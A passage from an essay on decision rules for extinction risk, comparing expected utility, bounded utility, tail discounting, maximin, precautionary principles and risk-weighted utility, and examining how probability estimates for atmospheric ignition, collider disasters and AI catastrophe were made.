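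They also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. This preference breaks continuity, one of the four rules that supported expected utility. The consistency argument is therefore weaker for people whose utility has no ceiling than for people whose utility has one.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling on value stops the mugger and the devil, because beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. But it also leads to strange results. Suppose 10^10 happy years would bring a person very close to the ceiling, and the person has to choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives 10^10 happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10^80 happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. The person may have to choose the first, because avoiding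 one second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

If the ceiling applies to the total value of the world, the importance of what we do can depend on events we can't affect. If enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter, and neither would human extinction.

A ceiling doesn't rule out favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was equally good. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose an action that would help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. In that case the world is far from the ceiling, so their gains count for more.

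These objections are much weaker against a ceiling on the value of *consumption*, the kind Jones uses. A billion times today's income would plausibly do a person little more good than a million times, but it is less plausible that a billion good lives are hardly better than a million, or that extra suffering stops mattering once there is enough of it. A ceiling on each person's utility also doesn't guarantee one for society, because on the total view, adding people can increase total utility without limit. The economist Antony Millner shows that some ways of combining people's preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it isn't infinitely bad for anyone in it.

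### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version of this idea fails because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Suppose we ignore probabilities below one in a million. A 1% chance of extinction during the next century is well above that limit, but the chance of extinction in any particular hour of it is about 1 in 88 million. If we looked at each hour separately, we would ignore the whole risk. Similarly, if 10,000 companies each ran a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each could call its own risk negligible, although together they would create a risk of about 1%.

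Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. It ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. This stops people from hiding a risk by dividing it into hours, but it doesn't prevent the problem with separate companies. It also creates an arbitrary boundary. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a person would still be open to Pascal's mugging just above it, giving up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough reward, but would ignore the same reward at 0.9 in 100,000.

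Weitzman objects to the common practice in climate economics of treating small and uncertain probabilities as exactly zero. If researchers can't tell whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, they can't tell which side of the limit it is on.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we can stop using decision theory when it leads to paradox, since people managed without it for most of history. This is reasonable in Pascal's case, where keeping his wallet is clearly common sense. It is less helpful when common sense is divided, as it is about a physics experiment with a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying the Earth.

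### Which calculations are in trouble?

These paradoxes all require either a tiny probability or unlimited value, and Jones's first model with γ = 2 has neither. Its utility is already bounded and the planner accepts a 4% risk, so capping utility or ignoring probabilities below 1 in 100,000 would not change the result. People don't generally consider it fanatical to insure a house, even though the chance of a fire is only about 1 in 300 each year, far lower than 4%.

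The 33% result comes from log utility, which has no upper bound, but the planner stops at about 55 times today's consumption. A bound that took effect only above that level would not change the answer. Pascal's mugging is therefore not a reason to doubt that log utility describes how people feel about extinction, though there are other good reasons to doubt it.

Other results are vulnerable because they depend entirely on unlimited utility. These include Jones's finding that infinite consumption can justify any risk short of certainty, and arguments that count 10^58 future lives at full value. The latter remain vulnerable even when the probability is moderate, because a 1% chance of losing 10^58 lives still outweighs almost anything that could happen to people alive today.

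A single project rarely changes the risk of extinction much, but tail discounting can still count its benefit, because it ignores unlikely outcomes rather than small changes in probability. Shulman and Thornley's AI research, for example, would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That would lower the total risk for the decade only from 1.85% to just under 1.849%, but a catastrophe with a 1.85% chance is not unlikely enough to ignore. The research therefore still counts, while the pint of beer doesn't, because Pascal thinks the plague itself has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being real.

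No sharp line separates the two kinds of case. Häggström would not object to releasing an AI model with a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilization. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but won't treat it as decisive on its own, because the puzzles about tiny probabilities are unsolved. Posner's collider, with a yearly risk of perhaps 1 in 10 million, falls in the same disputed range. Häggström thinks the present risk from AI is above 10%, far outside that range.

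He also describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, that risk would take almost five months off their life on average, so they should refuse by expected value as well as by common sense. Some people may still reject expected utility at a 1% risk because they want to give extra weight to the worst outcome, but that objection doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or unlimited values.

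## What decision rule could replace expected value?

Someone who rejects expected utility for decisions about extinction needs another way to choose. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators have proposed several rules, which we can compare using one example. Suppose a new technology would make everyone ten times richer, but adopting it means a 2% chance of human extinction over the next decade. Without it, incomes stay the same, and the chance of extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers is 1%.

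With the utility function from Jones's first model (γ = 2), a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's income and 6.9 at ten times that income, and extinction has a utility of 0. Expected utility is 0.98 × 6.9 = 6.76 with the technology and 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 without it. A planner who maximizes expected utility therefore adopts the technology, and would adopt it at any extinction risk up to about 14%.

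### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because a bullet is worse than a slap. People propose the rule for deep uncertainty because it uses no probabilities.

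Maximin can be far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 or 6 depending on how things turn out, and the other is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, giving up eight points in the good case to gain one in the bad case.

Extinction is the worst outcome of both options in the technology example, so maximin produces a tie. A common way to break ties is to compare the next-worst outcomes. These are survival at ten times today's income with the technology and survival at today's income without it, so maximin with this tie-break favours adoption, even if the technology had a 90% chance of killing everyone. But if the background risk were exactly zero, maximin would forbid the technology even at an extinction risk of 1 in 10^30.

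The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special circumstances. Gardiner built a precautionary principle from Rawls's three conditions and added a fourth:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes people can hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic.

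The example fails the first condition unless we remove the 1% and the 2%. Even then, the second condition is debatable. Multiplying income by ten raises utility by only 15% when γ is 2, but people would care a great deal about a technology that also cured most diseases. The larger problem is that Rawls's argument assumes the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but humanity might also die out without the technology.

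### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. For each way things could turn out, it measures how much worse an option does than the best alternative would have done. It then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The encyclopedia illustrates minimax regret with the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail. The death of the lake scores −12, and the compound's harm to animals scores −5. If we do nothing and the compound would have worked, our regret is 7 points. If we add it for no benefit, our regret is only 5, so minimax regret favours adding it. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, whereas adding the compound could fail and leave us with both harms, a total of −17.

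Minimax regret does give an answer in the technology example, but the answer depends on whether the technology would also prevent the background disasters. If it would, we could lose a life worth 6.9 by forgoing it and one worth 6 by adopting it, so the rule favours adoption. If it would not, the most we could regret about forgoing it is the missing 0.9 points of income, so the rule favours forgoing it. The 1% and 2% do not affect the answer in either case.

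### Precaution against catastrophic harm

Sunstein has argued for a more flexible form of precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay because the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

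The first two reasons correct for people who fail to follow expected value, so they give no grounds for rejecting the technology if the 2% is right. Only the third calls for a different rule. For such cases, Sunstein asks in a 2024 essay how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, but Sunstein might allow it because society can easily absorb a loss of $10 million.

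He also shows how maximin could bankrupt a society that faced many possible catastrophes. If each one were expensive to eliminate, the society might spend all its money on the first few and have none left to address a less severe but still terrible hazard with a 90% chance of occurring.

Sunstein's questions favour adopting the technology, because the worst case is equally bad with or without it and forgoing it means losing large gains. But this reasoning doesn't account for adoption doubling the risk. He partly avoids the problem with what he calls bounded uncertainty, where experts know a range but not a probability within it. If they knew only that the technology's risk was between 1% and 5%, they could still recommend it by expected utility, since the whole range is below 14%. If the range ran from 1% to 40%, they would have to use judgement. In the hardest cases Sunstein supports strong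 protective measures, writing that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it".

### Ruling out ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give two arguments for excluding risks of ruin from the weighing of costs and benefits altogether. Ruin means a loss from which a whole system cannot recover.

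One argument against using expected value is that extinction would be an infinite harm. If we measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, the total for extinction is infinite because extinction lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite gain can balance it.

The other argument is that someone who accepts a small risk of ruin as a reasonable exception has the same reason to accept the next one, and a long enough series of such risks almost certainly ends in ruin. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

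The argument from size cannot settle the technology example, because 1% of an infinite loss is as large as 2% of it. It also assumes that humanity would otherwise have lasted forever. If the future is finite, the loss is finite too and can again be weighed against other outcomes.

The argument from repetition is stronger, but it works only if the risk keeps recurring and doesn't shrink too quickly. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction, then half that, then half again, and so on forever, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving them all. Repetition can even favour the technology. If the background risk stays at 1% per decade, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years without the technology. If adopting it meant a single 2% risk and then permanent safety, humanity's odds of survival would be better with it from the third decade onwards.

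Taleb and colleagues would distrust that promise of safety. They warn that adding an intervention to ward off a threat may create new risks for the whole system, and they prefer to remove the cause of the danger. They compare promoting genetically modified crops as a defence against famine to urging people "to play Russian roulette in order to get out of poverty". By the same reasoning, a government worried about nuclear war should reduce its arsenal before it builds a dangerous machine that might keep the peace. That is good advice when the safer option is available, which is not always the case.

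They apply their principle only to harm that can spread worldwide. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local, but they place genetically modified crops firmly under the principle. Ten years later, Sunstein remarked that earlier writers' use of both technologies to illustrate worst-case reasoning looked badly out of date. Excluding ruin therefore still requires someone to judge which threats are genuine, and that judgement can be wrong.

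### What if every option is dangerous?

The main objection to strong precaution is that it forbids every option. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that inaction, strict regulation and everything in between can each create risks, so a principle that prohibits risky steps "leads in no direction at all".

Taleb and colleagues answer a simple version of this objection, that their principle would stop people from crossing the road. They reply that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else, and that others may learn from it. They also reject the idea that any tiny disturbance could end life on Earth, since the planet has survived trillions of them. On this view, Häggström's scenario of a street crossing that sets off a global catastrophe would not count as a risk of ruin.

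Hopster notes that critics and supporters of precaution seem to agree that it applies only to realistic threats. This restriction rules out the case of the stranger in the pub with his secret plague. It also answers the objection that any precaution might somehow cause a catastrophe of its own.

Neither reply resolves the technology example, because both dangers in it are realistic and global. One alternative is to choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction and consider gains only when those probabilities are equal. This rule would forgo the technology, since the risk of extinction is 1% without it and 2% with it. But it would also reject a cure for every disease if the cure raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. The rule also requires knowing the probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

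### Fixed limits on risk

Safety regulators often set a limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed its approach for nuclear power stations. It treats a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public who have not chosen the risk, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which involves comparing the reduction with its cost.

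A 2% risk over a decade is about 1 in 500 a year, 20 times the upper limit, so a regulator would reject the technology however rich it made people. The background risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year also exceeds the limit. But the limit applies to what an operator does, so it avoids the paralysis of broader forms of precaution. The drawback is that a regulator could ban a project that would reduce the total danger.

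These limits were not designed for extinction. If every person may face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a project with that chance of killing everyone would be allowed, even though it would cause an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Under the Executive's separate guideline for large accidents, an accident that kills 50 people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. At that limit, the average is one death per century. Allowing the same average for an accident that kills 8 billion people gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year, about 80 million times stricter than the individual limit.

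A limit can also be part of a larger rule. Sunstein describes experiments in which people chose how to distribute income. Most preferred to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and he suggests that precautions could work similarly. For extinction, this would mean rejecting any project whose extinction risk exceeds the limit and comparing the costs and benefits of the rest.

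### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's 2% is a personal limit of this kind, though he originally meant it more narrowly than Häggström's summary suggests. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined the Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang. He wrote that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02".

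Aaronson's estimate of the danger is a separate figure, though it is also about 2%. He gave it in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, as the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction. But he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. Even leaving AI aside, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%. Someone with those beliefs might reasonably accept some risk from AI in exchange for protection from other catastrophes, as well as for knowledge.

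In the technology example, a Faust parameter of 2% is just high enough to permit adoption. Häggström warned against accepting the same 2% again for each new AI model. Aaronson's definition does not justify doing so, because it refers to the risk he would accept in exchange for *all* the answers, and a single release would provide only some of them. The total risk of 35 equally dangerous releases would stay within 2% only if each carried a risk below about 1 in 1,700.

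A workable limit therefore has to cover a whole programme of development, including every competing company, and somebody has to track how much of the limit the companies have used. Häggström won't name his own Faust parameter, but he thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. One is that we can't assign precise probabilities. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more weight even when we can.

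The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility develops the second idea. As Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains, Buchak adds a function R, which represents a person's attitude to risk. It turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, and it always rises with the probability. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula can be written as:

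REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) · (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

The sum starts with the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each improvement, multiplied by R(x), where x is the chance of doing at least that well. If R(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is risk-averse.

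Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve offers 49 new species for certain, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second, by 50 to 49. With R(x) = x², the even chance of 100 gets a weight of only 0.25, so the second reserve is worth 25 and Sheila chooses the certain 49. Many people would consider that choice sensible.

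With the same R, the technology scores 0.98² × 6.9 = 6.63, against 0.99² × 6 = 5.88 for forgoing it. The planner still adopts it, because squaring makes a 2% risk count as roughly 4%, and the gain is much larger than that. With R(x) = xⁿ, the planner refuses only if n is at least about 14. A birdwatcher that cautious would rather see one new species for certain than have an even chance of seeing 10,000. Squaring has a larger effect when the gamble is closer to break-even. For the earlier bet on unlimited wealth, R(x) = x² lowers the risk cutoff from 14% to 7.4%.

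Buchak's rule violates the independence condition behind expected utility, which can lead to poor combinations of choices. Suppose Sheila must also choose between two reserves for the next day. One again offers 49 species for certain, and the other offers 100 exactly when the first day's risky reserve offers none. If she takes the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, but taking the risky reserve both times would guarantee her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and get the 100. If she doesn't know, he sees nothing irrational in taking the safe reserve both times.

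### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew shows that a more cautious rule can favor causing extinction over preventing it when it is combined with the total view, because on that view some futures are worse than extinction. He imagines donating either to a fund that works for a long and happy future or to one that works for a painless end to humanity. The last two columns of the table show how each donation would change the probabilities, in units of 1 in 10 billion.

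| Future | Value | Present chance | Happy-future fund | Painless-end fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Good but not great | 10^13 | Almost 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinct within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

Efforts to prevent extinction slightly raise the chance of misery because they may make the future long without making it happy. The happy-future fund still has the highest expected utility. But if R(x) = xⁿ and n is above 1.5, the painless-end fund is best and the happy-future fund is worst. At n = 1.5, a small increase in the chance of the miserable future counts 1,000 times as much as the same increase in the chance of the happy one. With Pettigrew's numbers, the painless-end fund is already the best option once n is above about 1.04. That is roughly the caution of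 a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 49 species than have an even chance of seeing 100.

Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse. He describes eight roped climbers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a serious fall. He thinks their leader should turn back, because someone who may cause serious harm to others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many people affected by humanity's future are likely to be cautious, so even a donor who isn't risk-averse might have to choose the painless-end fund.

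Pettigrew calls his inputs very speculative, and the result depends on them. The two extreme futures have chances of one in a million and one in a billion. Someone who ignored the best and the worst 1 in 100,000 of outcomes would be left with only a good future and extinction, and would fund prevention. The result also depends on misery being as bad as happiness is good. If the happy future contained enough art, science and other achievements that matter for their own sake, the happy-future fund could be the better choice, but at n = 1.5 that future would have to be about 600 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

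*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even a very risk-averse person need not hasten extinction, because it may be better to reduce the dangers that future people will face. This reply is strong because Pettigrew's donor has no option to work directly against long-lasting misery. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* questions the step from the climbers to humanity, arguing that no known rule for combining people's attitudes to risk works acceptably when our choices also determine who will exist.

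Many philosophers would treat the conclusion that we should hasten extinction as proof that one of the premises is false. In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew says he is agnostic about what to conclude. Maximin has the same problem as Buchak's rule. If survival could turn out worse than extinction, maximin favours certain extinction, without using any of Pettigrew's probabilities.

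### Where the numbers return

| Rule | Choice in the technology example | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Adopt | All probabilities and utilities |
| Maximin | Tie | Which outcomes count as possible |
| Minimax regret | Adopt if it prevents other disasters, otherwise forgo | The sizes of gains and losses |
| Excluding ruin | No verdict | Which threats count as genuine |
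| Lowest extinction risk | Forgo | The probabilities of extinction |
| Regulator's limit | Forgo | The probability and the limit |
| Faust parameter of 2% | Adopt, but only once | The probability and the limit |
| Risk-weighted utility, R(x) = x² | Adopt | All probabilities and utilities, and R |

Maximin, minimax regret and the exclusion of ruin all work without an exact probability for each outcome. But if they counted every imaginable disaster as possible, they would forbid almost everything. Someone has to decide which threats are realistic, which means setting a probability threshold, even an unwritten one. Sunstein makes this point about Gardiner's principle, arguing that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement of its probability.

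A fixed limit makes the threshold explicit. Its advantage over Jones's method is that a regulator can check a project against the limit without deciding how bad extinction would be or how much good a tenfold income would do. But whoever sets the limit has to justify choosing 2% rather than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 800 billion. They could compare the gains with the loss, as Jones does to calculate his cutoffs, but then they would have to answer those same questions. They could instead argue that nobody may impose more than a certain risk on other people, whatever the gain. That argument does not rely on a cost-benefit calculation, but regulators would still have to estimate a project's risk to compare it with the limit.

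## Are the probabilities good enough to calculate with?

Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model, yet the choice between them determines whether his planner runs the AI for 40 years or never starts it. His second model gives cutoffs for the risk, but someone who wants to act on a cutoff of 4.9% still has to know whether the real risk is higher or lower.

### Where a number can come from

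Researchers can estimate some natural risks by counting past events. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for an impact by an asteroid 10 km across. The probability of extinction from such an impact also depends on whether anyone could survive the aftermath.

The longer the world goes without an event, the stronger the evidence against a high yearly risk of it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The chance of a gap that long would be 4% if the yearly risk were 4%, 44% if it were 1%, and 99% if it were 0.01%. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 4%, but it hardly helps to choose between 1% and 0.01%.

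Near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis add some information, but someone has to judge how close each one was. Ten crises that each had a 1% chance of war give about a 10% chance of at least one war, while ten that each had a 10% chance give about 65%. Extrapolating from smaller disasters has a similar weakness, because the answer depends on how quickly the probability falls as disasters get larger, and there are no data on the largest ones.

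AI has no record of this kind, so the alternative is to break a catastrophe into steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes six transitions that lead from a hazardous use of AI to real-world effects, wide spread, failed intervention, civilization-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and finally an existential outcome. It argues that each transition needs its own evidence, and it gives no overall probability. If each transition had a 30% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 0.07% chance. At 50% each it would be 1.6%, and at 70% each it would be 12%. Other routes to disaster would add to the total.

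Most published figures for AI risk come from personal judgement. Ord's estimates are the best known, but according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he warns that they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. That may be enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but it is not precise enough for Jones's first model, in which the decision changes at a yearly risk of 1.67%.

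### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make the surrounding air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Edward Teller raised the possibility and worked on the calculations with Emil Konopinski before the first test in July 1945, but the surviving report dates from 1946.

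The report compares the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the physics was uncertain, the physicists chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains.

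A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air, or the energy would escape. According to the report, heating a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into heating that air. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started". But the report ends by mentioning a remote possibility that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and it calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

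It gives no probability of disaster. The figure that became associated with the story comes from an interview published in 1959, in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

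The physical argument that the first atomic bomb test would not ignite the atmosphere was strong without Compton's guess of a three-in-a-million chance. Multiplying that guess by the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive gives about 7,000 expected deaths, but this figure depends on the guess and is not evidence of how dangerous the test was.

### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the machine in Posner's example. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. They considered each of these conditions unlikely.

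Jaffe and colleagues also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 high-energy collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, compared with about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei planned at RHIC. The Moon has survived, which limits how often such collisions can produce a dangerous strangelet. But if strangelets formed only from gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energies and only at rest, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe. They doubted all three assumptions and relied mainly on the theoretical argument.

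Kent found serious mistakes in how physicists had described these results. The first version of the review said that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Another team used the rate of exploding stars to put the risk below 1 in 50 million over ten years, and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were at that bound, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

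Kent also stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. A bound of 1 in 50 million is compatible with a true risk of zero, so multiplying it by the world's population gives the highest expected death toll consistent with the evidence. Posner's calculation requires an actual probability, which this evidence cannot provide. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that a search at RHIC later found no sign of a strangelet, which is reassuring.

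The next worry was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for safety changed:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space had extra dimensions.
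- In 2003, a safety report said that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that physicists expected but had never observed.
- In 2004, a leading theorist questioned whether this evaporation happens.
- In 2008, a new analysis argued that the Earth would be safe even if it doesn't.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) summarizes the later argument. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. But a charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, and the Earth still exists. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside much denser stars, such as white dwarfs, and any that grew quickly enough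 to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago. The review found no basis for any conceivable threat.

Johnson worries about the reviewers' independence. Four of the 2008 review's five authors worked at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, and Ellis later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument was already a sufficient answer to each new worry, which may well be true. But a reader who can't check the physics has to rely on the reviewers being independent, and outside experts were hard to find because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research.

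### What if the argument is wrong?

A safety report can state the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much when the stated probability is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

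Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument. This accounts for nearly all of the reader's total risk, which is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

Serious mistakes are common enough to matter in practice. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. In 1954, weapons scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out a contribution from lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. At the LHC, a magnet broke apart in a 2007 test because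 of a simple imbalance of forces that four engineering reviews had missed.

Another example is the argument that colliders are safe because the Moon or the Earth has survived. The Earth's survival is weak evidence because nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. Even if planets were destroyed often, the survivors would still see a long, safe history. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed this out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, five years after the RHIC collider opened. They tried to correct for it using the Earth's age, reasoning that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most once in a billion years, and from this they calculated a yearly risk from colliders of less than one in a trillion.

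Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the correction contained a fundamental error. A planet that forms late doesn't need to survive any longer for observers to evolve than one that forms early. Frequent disasters would therefore reduce the numbers of early and late planets with observers in the same proportion, so we can't infer how frequent disasters are from the Earth's late formation. His objection applies to most of the disasters in question, but not to one that could also prevent planets from forming. Either way, the figure of one in a trillion was far more precise than the reasoning behind it could support.

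Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term (the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw) must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more analysis before the LHC went ahead.

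The weakness of their argument is that nobody has justified a higher figure either. If a safety argument fails, we go back to what we believed before hearing it, and there was little reason to expect colliders to destroy the Earth. Replacing the second 1-in-1,000 in their example with one in a billion leaves the total almost exactly at the reported figure. The formula shows that readers should not take a reported one in a billion at face value, but it doesn't provide a figure to use instead.

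"Probing the Improbable", by Ord and colleagues, suggests ways to make a safety case more reliable. A second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails, and the paper praises the analysis of black holes for using several. It also recommends having one team try to prove that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses the risk. But arguments that rely on the same physics can all fail together, so using several may add less protection than it seems to.

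The effect is different for AI because the estimates are not tiny. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly risk at 1% but has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the true risk in that case is zero, the overall estimate falls to 0.8%, and Jones's planner would start the AI. If it is 10%, the overall estimate rises to 2.8%, and the planner would refuse.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to see whether debate could bring such estimates closer together. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. Over four months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasion.

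In the forecasting tournament reported in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. Participants exchanged millions of words and had a financial reason to persuade each other, but their forecasts did not converge, and Karger and colleagues wondered why.

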